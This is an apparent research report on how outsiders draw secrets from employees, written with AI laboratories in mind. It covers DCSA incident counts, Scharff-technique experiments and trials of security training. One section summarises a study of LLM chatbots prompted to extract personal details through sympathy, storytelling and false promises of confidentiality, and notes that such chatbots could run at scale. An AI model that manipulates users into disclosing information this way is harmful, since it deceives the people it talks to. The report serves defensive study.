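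The statistics probably understate how common face-to-face approaches are. An employee can forward a suspicious email in seconds, but reporting a conversation means remembering it and explaining why it seemed odd. In fiscal 2024, email accounted for 32% of reported incidents and conferences for 8%. If employees were four times as likely to report an email as an approach at a conference, equal numbers of each would produce those figures. Nobody has measured the real difference in reporting rates, so the fourfold figure is only an illustration.

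Conferences accounted for 8% of incidents, which is about 220, or roughly four a week. One example in the fiscal 2024 results is a trade-show visitor who drew a system and asked about its parts. Chen Nengkuan had used a drawing in a similar way when he questioned Peter Lee. The figures would not include an engineer who improved the visitor's drawing but suspected nothing and so did not report it.

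Counting incidents also gives every approach equal weight. A web form that a contractor deletes after a minute counts as one incident, and a delegation whose members spend a day with the company's engineers might also count as one. Visits could therefore be uncommon and still lead to more disclosures than web forms.

Given these figures, an AI laboratory with an hour to spend on training has reason to give more time to unexpected invitations, consulting offers and job applications than to factory-tour tactics. It still has reason to cover visitors, especially if it receives many.

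### British and German counts of online approaches

Britain and Germany have published counts of approaches made through professional networking sites, which their security services say foreign intelligence services use to find people with useful knowledge. In December 2017, after a nine-month investigation of fake profiles, Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, said that Chinese intelligence had used LinkedIn to contact more than 10,000 Germans.

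In April 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals over the previous five years. Its director general, Ken McCallum, told the BBC in October 2023 that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

The 2021 figure covered British nationals and several hostile states, whereas McCallum was speaking about people in Britain and about China, so the two figures don't show that approaches in Britain doubled in two and a half years. Both are also running totals, which can only rise. Finding one more busy fake account could add hundreds of people, even if the account had sent its messages years earlier.

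Investigators who find a fake profile can count the people it contacted. Unlike DCSA's method, this does not depend on the targets suspecting anything. But the count misses people contacted by profiles that investigators have not found, and it may include thousands who ignored an invitation to connect.

The European totals are not comparable with DCSA's 2,900 incidents because they count people contacted, in some cases over several years, while DCSA counts probable attempts that contractors reported in one year. None of the totals shows how many people disclosed something. A joint bulletin in June 2026 warned about recruitment through job sites. The warning is evidence of official concern, but it does not help to estimate how many approaches succeed.

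### Gaps in DCSA's oversight

DCSA's count depends on contractors following the reporting rules, but the agency often does not inspect them. *Industrial Security* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that DCSA carries out less than 40% of its required inspections of contractor facilities. In fiscal 2025 it conducted just over 4,600 security reviews with about 470 staff. It oversees 13,000 facilities, or about 28 for each member of staff.

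An inspection is a good opportunity to ask why a company with hundreds of engineers has reported no suspicious contacts all year. The company may have received none, or its employees may not know what to report. Without an inspection, DCSA may struggle to tell which is true.

GAO also reports that DCSA documented 815 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities. A violation is a failure to follow the rules in a way that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information, such as putting it on an unclassified computer system. Violations are not cases of foreign outsiders obtaining secrets, so adding them to the 2,900 incidents would be a mistake. DCSA would probably find more violations if it completed more inspections.

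GAO found that DCSA had not developed the tools its field staff needed to assess regional risks, and that its computer system could not easily identify regional trends. Although GAO does not discuss this, these gaps could make reports less useful, because it would be harder to notice that one outsider had approached several companies in the same area. Each company might see only a single harmless question, just as each employee does when a visitor spreads questions across a group.

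In 2019 DCSA began setting up a centre to take over some oversight work from its regional offices. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 regional staff, and participants in every group said that the centre had too few people and did little to reduce risk. The participants were not chosen at random, but their criticism is hard to dismiss because it was so consistent and came from the people the centre was supposed to help.

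The Defense Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations and submitted plans for them in August 2026, but all four were still open afterward. It plans to identify and document what staff need from the regional tools by December 2026, so working tools may take longer. It also plans to change how often facilities need a review. If DCSA requires fewer reviews, the percentage it completes will rise even if it inspects no more facilities.

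### No comparable count for AI companies

No government agency or AI laboratory has published a comparable count for AI companies, and Google's reported rise in honey traps is not a substitute. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

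AI appears in DCSA's results only as a technology that contractors work on. ExecutiveGov lists AI-enabled software among the targets in fiscal 2025 but gives no percentage. Mondaq notes that electronics replaced software among the three most targeted categories that year. A category can fall in the ranking even as incidents in it increase, so this change doesn't show that outsiders lost interest in AI. IANS notes that the figures cover cleared contractors and universities, not AI firms alone. A laboratory would contribute reports only if it had been cleared for classified work.

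A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their technology, including by helping them vet staff. These partnerships could give laboratories somewhere to report suspicious contacts. Because participation is voluntary, the first count of reports might mostly reflect which companies joined and how carefully they looked.

A laboratory could make its own count more informative by defining an approach the same way each year and publishing its number of employees alongside the number of reports. It could also estimate how many approaches its employees miss by having authorised testers make a known number of them. If employees reported 20 out of 100 test approaches, 50 reports of real ones would suggest about 250 real approaches. That estimate would probably be too low, because a skilled outsider is likely to be harder to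 notice than a tester.

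## Laboratory experiments on drawing out information

Official counts include only approaches that somebody noticed. In a laboratory, psychologists can count disclosures directly because they invent the secrets. They give participants a set of facts, tell an interviewer some of those facts, and record the conversation. They can then compare what each participant revealed with what the participant thinks they revealed.

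The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and their colleagues have run many laboratory experiments on the Scharff technique. Other researchers have tested whether chatbots can draw out personal information.

### Hanns Scharff's method

Hanns Scharff interrogated Allied prisoners for Germany during the Second World War. He studied captured training manuals and his colleagues' interrogations to learn how prisoners protected secrets. Many planned to say very little, or to work out what the interrogator wanted and withhold it. They also saw no point in hiding what the interrogator already knew.

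May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, divide the technique into five tactics. The interviewer is friendly, asks few questions or none, and begins by laying out facts that are already known. To learn something specific, the interviewer makes a claim for the other person to confirm or deny. The interviewer treats anything new in the answer as old or unimportant.

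Each tactic counters one of the prisoners' plans. The interviewer asks few questions, so prisoners who plan to refuse questions have little to refuse. The interviewer also shows no reaction that prisoners could use to guess what information is wanted. Laying out known facts puts pressure on prisoners who want to seem helpful, because they have to add something beyond those facts. They may also assume that the interviewer knows much more, and so reveal new information because they think the interviewer already has it.

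Confirming a claim can also feel like less of a betrayal than answering a question, as it may have for Peter Lee when he nodded in the Beijing hotel room.

Interviewers seem more knowledgeable when they don't boast about what they know. May and Granhag ran two experiments, each with 60 participants, in which an interviewer presented the same seven facts over the phone. With some participants, the interviewer first claimed to have most of the important information already, while the others heard only the facts. The interviewer then broke off to take another call, and participants filled in a questionnaire. Those who had heard only the facts thought the interviewer knew more, and they searched less for gaps in the interviewer's knowledge.

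These experiments measured impressions, not disclosures, but they suggest that staff should be at least as careful with a stranger who simply talks like an insider as with one who claims to be well informed.

### The planned-attack experiments

*Eliciting intelligence from sources* (Granhag, Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz, 2015) reports the first scientific test of the technique, with 93 participants. It introduced a scenario that later experiments reused. Each participant plays an informant who knows part of a plan for a terrorist attack. The informant needs police help to leave the country but has close ties to the group planning the attack, and so has reason to tell the police something but not everything.

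After studying the facts, the participant talks to an interviewer who uses either Scharff's tactics or the "direct approach", a mixture of open and specific questions. The researchers count how many of the facts the participant revealed were new to the interviewer. They also ask participants how much new information they think they revealed and what they think the interviewer was trying to find out.

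The table compares six experiments. The first three come from Oleszkiewicz's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence*, and the fourth from *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*. The fifth comes from *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman, 2017), and the sixth from *Eliciting information from small cells of sources* (Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman, 2016).

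| Set-up | Participants | New information from the Scharff technique, compared with direct questions | How much Scharff participants thought they had revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone interview | 60 | More | Less than they had |
| Face to face, with lying allowed | 119 | More when the claims included the correct answer | Less than they had |
| Informants with different levels of willingness and knowledge | 200 | More, especially from less cooperative informants | Less than they had |
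| Phone interview, with two ways of making claims | 90 | More | Less than they had |
| Three interviews per person | 66 | More | Less, but the difference was not significant |
| Groups of three, interviewed one at a time | 180 | The same | Less than they had |

Participants who faced direct questions usually made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much they had revealed. In the thesis experiments with 119 and 200 participants, those interviewed with the Scharff technique also found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted.

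In the face-to-face experiment, interviewers learned more when their claims included the right answer than when they mixed right and wrong ones. Participants had a reason not to correct errors because they wanted to protect the group. A researcher at a conference has less reason to hold back a correction, so the deliberate error technique may work better there than it did in the laboratory.

Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, statistically combined the results of the experiments and concluded that the Scharff technique draws out more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable, and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed. He cautioned that many questions remained, that researchers had not tested every element of Scharff's wartime methods, and that the field needed measures closer to practical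 outcomes.

His last caution matters a great deal for AI companies. If every new fact counts as one unit, the name of a terrorist group counts as much as the location of the bomb. An AI employee who revealed five office routines would score higher than one who revealed a single training method, though the method might be far more useful to a competitor.

Combining the experiments also cannot remove a weakness they all share. Granhag or Oleszkiewicz worked on most of them, and the experiments used similar stories about a planned attack. If people treat such a story differently from a real secret, repeating the experiment will produce the same error.

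### Tests with police and military interviewers

In the basic experiments, interviewers using the direct approach followed a set protocol. Real interviewers can adapt, so these experiments may overstate the Scharff technique's advantage. *Eliciting information from human sources* describes a harder test, with 64 Norwegian police officers who worked with informants. Half of them learned the technique, while the others used whatever methods they preferred. The trained officers seemed less eager for information but collected more of it.

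A later experiment with 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers had a less favourable result. About half of them received two and a half hours of training, and every officer then called two students playing informants. Trained officers learned an average of 4.9 new facts per student, compared with 4.2 for untrained officers, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the trained officers finished sooner, after about 16 minutes instead of 20.

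Untrained officers often pressured the students, questioned whether their information was reliable, or showed disappointment, whereas all the trained officers presented at least half of the known facts at the start. The more facts an officer presented, the more the student tended to underestimate how much they had revealed, but officers who presented more facts did not learn more. With experienced interviewers, the technique may therefore help mainly by making people less aware of how much they have revealed, rather than by getting them to reveal more.

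### What people think they gave away

An employee who doesn't realise they disclosed something cannot report it, so the company has no reason to warn colleagues, change its plans or look into the outsider. It may even count the conversation as a success for its training.

In the military experiment, students who had talked to untrained officers thought they had revealed an average of 7.3 new facts, but the true average was 4.2. Those who had talked to trained officers estimated 5.4, and the true average was 4.9. Although this average estimate was close, about 35% of the students who had talked to trained officers underestimated what they had revealed, compared with 13% of those who had talked to untrained officers.

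Overestimates are less dangerous for a company than underestimates. If an employee reports seven disclosures and only four were real, the security team wastes some time on the other three, but if the employee reports only two of the four, the team doesn't know to ask about the rest.

The way the researchers calculated these estimates suggests a practical remedy. Students marked on a checklist everything they thought they had said, and then everything they thought the officer had already known. A student's estimate included only the facts they marked as said but not as already known. Students could therefore remember everything they had said and still underestimate how much new information they had revealed, because they wrongly believed the officer already knew it.

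A company could avoid that error by asking employees to report what they said, even if the outsider seemed to know it already. Otherwise, an employee who confirmed the size of a training run might leave that out of the report because the stranger "obviously knew". The security team can judge this better because it can check whether the figure was public.

The students' sense of what the officer wanted was also unreliable. Direct questions from untrained officers made students more confident that they understood the officer's aims. These students rated the aims 5.3 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.0 among students who faced trained officers. But the two groups were about equally accurate, scoring 0.37 and 0.36 when their guesses were compared with the aims the officers had listed.

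A debriefing officer who asks "What do you think they were after?" may get a confident but wrong answer. It would be safer to ask which subjects came up, who raised them, and what the employee said about each.

### Student participants and invented secrets

Most of the people giving up information in these experiments were students. In May and Granhag's first experiment, 42 of the 60 participants studied psychology, and participants received course credit or 10 euros. An AI researcher is likely to know their subject far better than a student knows a terrorist plot memorised 20 minutes earlier. Expertise might help the researcher spot a leading claim, but it also gives them much more to reveal.

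The stakes were small. Students in the military experiment received about $23 and could earn about $55 more for striking the right balance between saying too little and too much. A real employee who reveals a secret could lose their job. That fear would probably make people more careful in conversations they recognised as risky, but would help less in ones that seemed harmless.

The experiments also required participants to talk. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* explains that real informants often have conflicting goals, such as wanting to stop a gang while fearing its revenge, and that researchers try to create a similar conflict by telling participants to cooperate to some extent. This is a reasonable model of a police informant, but an employee can end a conversation about work at any moment without losing a way out of the country. The number of facts students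 revealed is therefore a poor estimate of how many an employee would reveal.

The technique's advantage over direct questions may apply to employees better than the raw numbers do. In the experiment with 200 participants, the advantage was greatest with the less cooperative informants, who were more like an employee who doesn't want to disclose anything. However, even those informants had agreed to an interview.

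Participants also knew that the other person wanted information. A Scharff interviewer in the laboratory hides which facts matter, while an elicitor at a playground or a poster session also hides that there is an interview. People who don't know they are being interviewed have less reason to be on guard, so the experiments may understate how often elicitation works outside the laboratory. But they might overstate it, because participants had to share something and lost almost nothing by sharing too much. It is hard to say which error is larger without an experiment on employees protecting real information.

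### Repetition, isolation and forewarning

In an experiment that interviewed each person three times, the Scharff technique produced more new information in total than direct questions did. The repeated interviews resemble the peppering of a single employee. But because every participant had three interviews, the experiment compares two styles of questioning and does not show how much the repetition added.

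The military experiment offers some evidence on questioning several people in turn. The researchers had taught some officers to use what the first student told them when they called the second. Students called second by a trained officer thought the officer had known about 15 facts in advance, while those called first thought the officer had known about 12. With untrained officers, the order of the calls made no significant difference to that estimate.

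Yet the trained officers learned fewer new facts from the second student than from the first, an average of 3.6 compared with 6.2. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted a fact as new only once even if both students revealed it. The result is mixed for the peppering calculation, in which a visitor grows more successful with each conversation. The visitor may become more convincing but has less left to learn. That drawback would not apply to someone who wants one particular fact and has not yet obtained it.

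The nearest evidence on divide and conquer is the experiment with groups of three. Members planned together, but Granhag and colleagues interviewed each of them separately. Those who met a Scharff interviewer overestimated how much the other members had revealed. An employee with that belief could see little point in guarding what a colleague seems to have already given away. Because every interview was separate, the experiment could not test whether a colleague's presence protects anyone. Testing that would require interviewing some people alone and others with a colleague beside them.

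Warning people about the method did not help much in one experiment. Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, interviewed 120 participants and told half of them about a way to resist. Those participants were to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and offer only that, so that they would seem cooperative without revealing anything new.

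Participants who knew the strategy revealed an average of 1.62 facts that the interviewer already had, compared with 1.65 for the others. The informed participants tried more ways of resisting a Scharff interviewer, but their answers were no safer. The strategy depends on judging the interviewer's knowledge correctly, and the Scharff technique is designed to distort that judgement.

The results don't show that training employees is useless. Rantamäki and colleagues gave participants information rather than practice, and they recommended more comprehensive training for future experiments. The strategy also differs from what a company would normally teach. Employees don't need to guess what a stranger knows if they can change the subject, give a prepared answer or decline to discuss their work.

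The result counts against letting staff confirm whatever an outsider already knows, because employees would have to judge what the outsider knows, and the participants did this badly. It is safer to let staff discuss only what the company has published, because they can check what that includes.

### Chatbots that ask personal questions

A human interviewer needs training, time and patience. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether software could do some of an interviewer's work. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. The researchers did not retrain the models, so building such a chatbot would take little technical skill.

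Some participants used an ordinary assistant. Others used a chatbot that openly asked for personal details, or one that dealt with the user's request before asking. The rest used chatbots that also dealt with the request first, but offered sympathy, told short stories about other people, and promised confidentiality. The researchers initially told participants only that the study was about their experience with the chatbot. Afterwards, they explained the study's full purpose and let people withdraw their data.

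| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | Participants' reactions | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Very few | Low perceived risk | 3 |
| Asks openly | Most | Discomfort in 34% of conversations | 16 |
| Helps, then asks | About as many as the chatbot that asks openly | Discomfort in 19% of conversations | 17 |
| Sympathetic | Fewer than those two, but more than the ordinary assistant | No reported discomfort, and as much trust as in the ordinary assistant | 4 |

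The last column comes from a random sample of participants who admitted giving false details. The researchers checked what they had told the chatbot against their recruitment records, or looked for obviously made-up details, and confirmed 40 cases.

Zhan and colleagues consider the sympathetic chatbot the most effective, even though it obtained fewer details than the two blunter ones. People trusted it more and lied to it less, which supports their view. The researchers' totals count every detail a participant gave, true or false, so they overstate how much accurate information the blunter chatbots obtained. It is unclear whether removing the false details would change the order. As with the trained military officers, the gentler method's clearest advantage was that it troubled people less.

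The researchers also asked people to fill in a form with personal details in return for a more personalised chat. On the form, 24% disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the inquisitive chatbots. About 6% answered every question on the form, compared with more than 80% in the chats. A form shows all its questions at once, before the user has received anything, so some of the difference may come from timing rather than from the conversation.

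Participants mostly disclosed details such as age, hobbies and country, which no employer had told them to protect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI researcher would tell a chatbot about an unpublished training method. But job titles were among the more common disclosures, and an outsider could use those to decide whom to approach next.

The largest of the three models obtained more details than the two smaller ones, one of which did badly because it often stopped asking questions after the first few exchanges. All three are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models can hold better conversations, so they might obtain more, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

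Automation would matter even if a chatbot were much worse than a person at drawing out secrets, because software can hold hundreds of conversations at once. Suppose each conversation has an independent 1% chance of leading to a disclosure. An outsider would then need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of getting at least one disclosure. One person holding three long conversations a day would need about 100 days to do this, while software could perhaps do it in an afternoon.

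If each of those 300 employees has a 1% chance of reporting the approach, there is likewise a 95% chance that at least one will report it. As with peppering by a human visitor, the report protects the others only if the company can warn them in time. The company may have weeks to do that when one person is asking the questions, but it would have only hours if software held all the conversations on the same afternoon.

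## Trials of training against social engineering

Few participants in the laboratory experiments had any training in protecting information, so those experiments are better evidence of how people disclose information than of how to prevent it. To test training, researchers have to train some employees, leave others untrained, and then have someone try to deceive both groups. No published trial appears to have done this with elicitation. The closest trials tested whether a warning stops people from giving a stranger their keys, their bank details or control of their computers. The largest trials tested whether training stops employees from clicking on phishing emails.

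### Office keys

*The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) is the experiment closest to an ordinary conversation. The researchers sent 31 strangers to the offices of 118 university employees to ask them for their keys. Beforehand, the researchers had told about half of the employees, chosen at random, about the dangers of social engineering, how to recognise it and how to respond. Of the employees who had received this warning, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of those who had not.

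The warning therefore prevented about one handover for every four people who received it, a large effect for such a cheap measure. More than a third of those warned were still willing to give a stranger their key. Half the visitors used authority to back up the request, but this made no significant difference.

Bullée's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering*, reports results for 162 employees. Of those who weren't warned, 58.6% handed over the key, compared with 37.0% of those who were. These percentages fit groups of 116 unwarned and 46 warned employees, so probably none of the employees added since 2015 were warned. If so, the thesis gives a better estimate of how often unwarned staff hand over the key, but it doesn't repeat the test of the warning.

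People are bad at predicting how they would behave. In a survey of Dutch academic researchers that Bullée describes in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, only 3% said they would give a stranger their office key. A company that asks its staff after training whether they would disclose a secret will probably get equally reassuring answers, which would be about as unreliable.

A request for a key is also easier to recognise than elicitation. Most people know that strangers don't normally ask for keys, and an employee who gives one away knows they have done so, while one who confirms a training method over lunch may not realise they have disclosed anything. A warning that works by making odd requests stand out could therefore help less against elicitation, where the questions can seem ordinary.

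### A phone call one or two weeks later

The thesis also draws on a telephone experiment from *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), in which Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students call 48 scientific staff members at the University of Twente. The callers said the employee's computer was sending spam and that a small program from an unfamiliar website would fix it. To get the program, the employee had to enter a full employee number.

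The people they called were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, and assistant and associate professors, who resemble AI researchers more than most employees do. Either one week or two weeks before the calls, some research groups had received an emailed leaflet about how such scams work and a card holder that said "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

| Warning | Employees | Installed the program |
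|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The warning appeared to work very well after one week and not at all after two, but each warned group had only 11 people, so one person changes a group's result by nine percentage points. Bullée and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between employees warned a week earlier and those given no warning (p = 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that comparison and for the one between one week and two.

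The researchers also counted employees as warned only if they remembered the material, and put everyone else in the unwarned group. They had meant to warn about two thirds of the potential participants, yet more than half ended up in the unwarned group, so some people in that group had probably received the leaflet and forgotten it. People who read security leaflets carefully may also be more careful on the phone, so the benefit after one week could partly reflect who was in each group.

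All 11 people in the two-week group remembered the warning, but six of them still installed the program, so forgetting that the leaflet existed can't explain their behaviour. One explanation Bullée and colleagues suggest is that they didn't connect a general warning about scams with a helpful person on the phone.

In the thesis's larger telephone sample of 92 people, 40% of unwarned employees installed the program, compared with 17.2% of warned ones. The gap of 23 percentage points is still large, but it is smaller than the original 37, as often happens when researchers add data to a striking early result.

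### Shoppers who gave away their bank details

Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, tested requests for information, which are closer to elicitation than requests for keys or downloads. They asked people in the shopping district of a Dutch town for their email address and nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number, and asked those who shopped online what they had bought and where. Before making these requests, they asked some people questions meant to remind them of online crime, and warned others not to disclose personal information.

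Of all the people asked, 79.1% gave an email address and 43.5% gave the bank digits. About nine in ten of the online shoppers named the product and the shop. Neither the reminder nor the warning reduced disclosure, and there were signs that the warning increased it.

These results look hard to reconcile with the key experiment, since the shoppers had heard the warning only moments before. One difference is that the university staff learned how an attack works and what to do, while the shoppers were only told not to disclose personal information. They had to decide for themselves what counted, and may not have thought that half an account number did. Junger and colleagues concluded that people need to learn which information is sensitive. AI researchers likewise need to learn which details of their unpublished methods are sensitive.

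If disclosure did increase, a plausible reason is that someone who warns you about fraudsters seems unlikely to be one. If so, the effect should not worry a company whose own security team gives the warning, but an elicitor could exploit it.

*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullee and Junger, 2020) combined 19 studies with 23,146 participants. Some measures were highly effective and others had no effect. Intensive training worked better than light training, and narrowly focused training worked better than training that covered many topics. This is evidence against covering elicitation only briefly in a yearly security course, alongside topics such as passwords and tailgating. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the studies differed in many other ways, such as who took part and how soon afterwards the researchers tested them.

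### The hospital trial

Phishing trials are less like elicitation, but they are far larger and follow people for longer. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. The emails used ten stories, such as a shared document, a traffic ticket or a change to the vacation policy.

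The organisation divided its employees at random into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in an email landed on a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and either general or adapted to the email that had fooled the employee. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

| Story in the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, training groups | Difference in percentage points |
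|---|---|---|---|
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% | 2.1 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.3 |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% | −0.3 |
| Average of all ten stories | 13.8% | 12.0% | 1.7 |

The third column averages the four training groups, and the differences come from unrounded figures. The overall effect is statistically significant but small. Training prevented about one click for every 58 emails sent to the training groups.

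The login email shows why the absolute difference matters. Training cut clicks on it by two thirds, but that meant only about two fewer people in every hundred clicked. A reduction of 1.7 percentage points also does little to protect a team. If ten people each have a 13.8% chance of clicking, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them will. At 12.0% each, the chance is 72%.

The story in the email affected clicks much more than the training did. Employees without training were 19 times as likely to click on the vacation email as on the one about Outlook passwords. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in August would have seen clicks fall by 95% without training anyone. Many companies judge their training by this kind of trend, without an untrained group for comparison.

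Only people who clicked reached the training page. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, so more than 90% of the people in the training groups received the second email without any training from the trial. The small effect therefore doesn't mean that those who saw the page learned nothing from it.

More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed the training in less than 24% of cases. According to HR Dive, about three quarters spent a minute or less on it. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering this kind of training to busy people rather than the effect of taking it.

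People who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email. The training may work on people who pay attention, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish training and to check links. Ho and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right. People who completed the static pages clicked more often later, which is hard to explain as an effect of reading them and is a reason for some caution about the interactive result too.

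### Yearly courses and earlier trials

The hospital's employees also had to take a general security course every year, much of it about social engineering. Because they took it at different times, Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished it with people who had finished it months before. They found no significant relationship between time since the course and clicking. The odds of clicking fell by about 0.2% for each extra 30 days, so recent trainees did slightly worse, if anything.

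This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised trial, because nearly everyone had taken the course at some point. If the course had a benefit that lasted for years, people trained recently and people trained long ago would also have clicked equally often. Such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, given how quickly people forget training in other studies, but the comparison can't rule it out. It does count against the idea that a yearly course makes people more alert for the next few months.

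Earlier workplace trials gave mixed results. Ho and colleagues describe a trial that Lain and colleagues published in 2022, in which about 14,000 employees of a large company received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Those who saw a training page after clicking did worse afterwards than those who saw none. In a smaller trial two years later, Lain's team found that training helped slightly, but an email that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. The training may have helped mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, rather than by teaching them to recognise it.

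Caputo and colleagues had earlier found no significant effect of training over three rounds of emails. Siadati and colleagues found a benefit among 19,000 employees of one company, but they had no randomised control group and used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without training. The randomised trials in real workplaces found effects ranging from slight harm to slight benefit, so another training page shown after a click is unlikely to work much better.

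### Filters and reports

The hospital trial accidentally tested a technical defence. The security team had to set the email system to let the simulated messages through. In two of the eight months it set this up incorrectly for one group, and the system quarantined nearly all of that group's emails. Real attackers work harder than a training company to get past filters, so the trial overstates the filter's benefit, but its advantage over the training was very large.

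*TrainShield* (Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that monitors what someone types into a web page. If the text contains something like a credit card number, the program disables the submit button, explains the risk and asks a question about it. The person can then delete the number or confirm that it is meant to be there. In a preliminary study, people found the prototype useful and preferred it to long courses, but the paper does not report whether it changed how they behaved.

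Such a tool looks for patterns, like the format of a card number, but a sentence explaining why a training run failed has no set format. The tool also can't block a spoken answer.

Reporting transfers more easily to conversations. Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025), in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, point out that one employee who quickly reports a phishing email can protect the whole company. In a workplace experiment with three phishing tests, Xiaowei Chen found that trained employees reported more of them than untrained employees did. Of the types of training, only role-playing made employees significantly more inclined to ask for help than those with no training.

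These results are encouraging for training against elicitation, because practising a conversation is more like role-play than like reading a web page. But conversations are harder to report than emails, so training could greatly increase reports of suspicious emails while barely changing reports of odd questions at conferences.

### Why some reviews find larger effects

Anyone who reads only the reviews of this research could come away thinking that training works well. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies and found an overall effect of d = 0.75. Here d is the difference between the average results of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

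d = (trained average − untrained average) / standard deviation

If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.75 means the average trained person does better than about 77% of untrained people. By the usual conventions, that is a medium to large effect.

The average combines two different results. Prümmer and colleagues found an effect of 1.02 on knowledge, attitudes and intentions, but only 0.36 on behaviour. The confidence interval for behaviour runs from −0.09 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with no effect or with quite a large one. They conclude that current training clearly fails to change behaviour, which is a stronger claim than such a wide interval allows.

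Of the studies, 48 measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions and 33 measured behaviour, according to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a post by one of the researchers on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog. Some of the 33 measured behaviour by asking participants what they did. Such answers probably make training look better than it is, given how badly the Dutch academics predicted their own behaviour.

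The researchers were not certain why the gap was so large, but they suspect that training treats very different habits in the same way. Games, presentations and discussions did not differ significantly in their effects, so the researchers propose designing training around each behaviour instead of looking for one best format. For elicitation, training would teach staff to decline to answer friendly questions, most obviously by having them practise it.

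Training can easily produce a respectable gain on a test of knowledge. For example, *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait* (Okwata and Razzaque, 2026) matched the format of a lesson to each person's personality, such as a podcast for extraverts. People who had this training scored 35.9 out of 40 on a quiz afterwards, compared with 30.8 for people who had watched an ordinary video (d = 0.62).

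The quiz had four questions worth ten points each, so the advantage amounts to about half a question. Okwata and Razzaque tested 74 people immediately after a single session and never followed up. They also assigned the first people who contacted them to the video and later ones to the new training, so the groups may have differed from the start. They acknowledge these limits and call for a randomised study. Their result is very weak evidence of how anyone would respond to a call from a stranger.

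Many studies of cybersecurity training have weak designs. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* examined 142 papers, most of which reported positive effects whatever the topic or method. Most of the studies were not experiments, and samples were often small. Many tested the same people before and after training, a design that can't separate the effect of the training from practice at the test. Pfister and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on awareness campaigns and found that about 76% relied on students, simulated settings or whoever was available at one organisation.

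According to *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing*, field experiments give more realistic results because people don't know they are being tested, but spam filters, office hours and the IT department can interfere. A large, randomly assigned control group corrects for most of this interference because it affects everyone alike, so the hospital trial deserves more weight than many quizzes.

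That result is not conclusive, though, because the Dutch office experiments also measured what people did and found effects more than ten times as large. They tested people within days or weeks, gave the lesson to everyone in the warned group instead of only to those who had already failed, and started from a much higher failure rate, which left more room for improvement. They were also small enough that chance may have affected their results. Each of these factors probably explains some of the difference, but no trial has varied them one at a time.

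### How quickly training wears off

In the telephone experiment, the benefit of training seemed to vanish between the first week and the second. Studies of security quizzes suggest a slower decline. Ho and colleagues cite several in which scores had returned to their starting level after four or five months, and one in which the gains from a single session had disappeared after a month. None of these studies measured disclosure in conversation, and the estimates differ so much that nobody can say how long the effects of elicitation training would last.

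Even so, the general pattern of fading benefits is a problem for yearly courses. If training halved an employee's chance of disclosing something, and that benefit then shrank by half every month, the chance would be 50% lower on the day of the course, 25% lower after a month and about 6% lower after three months.

| How often the company repeats the training | Average reduction over the year |
|---|---|
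| Once a year | 6% |
| Every three months | 21% |
| Every month | 36% |

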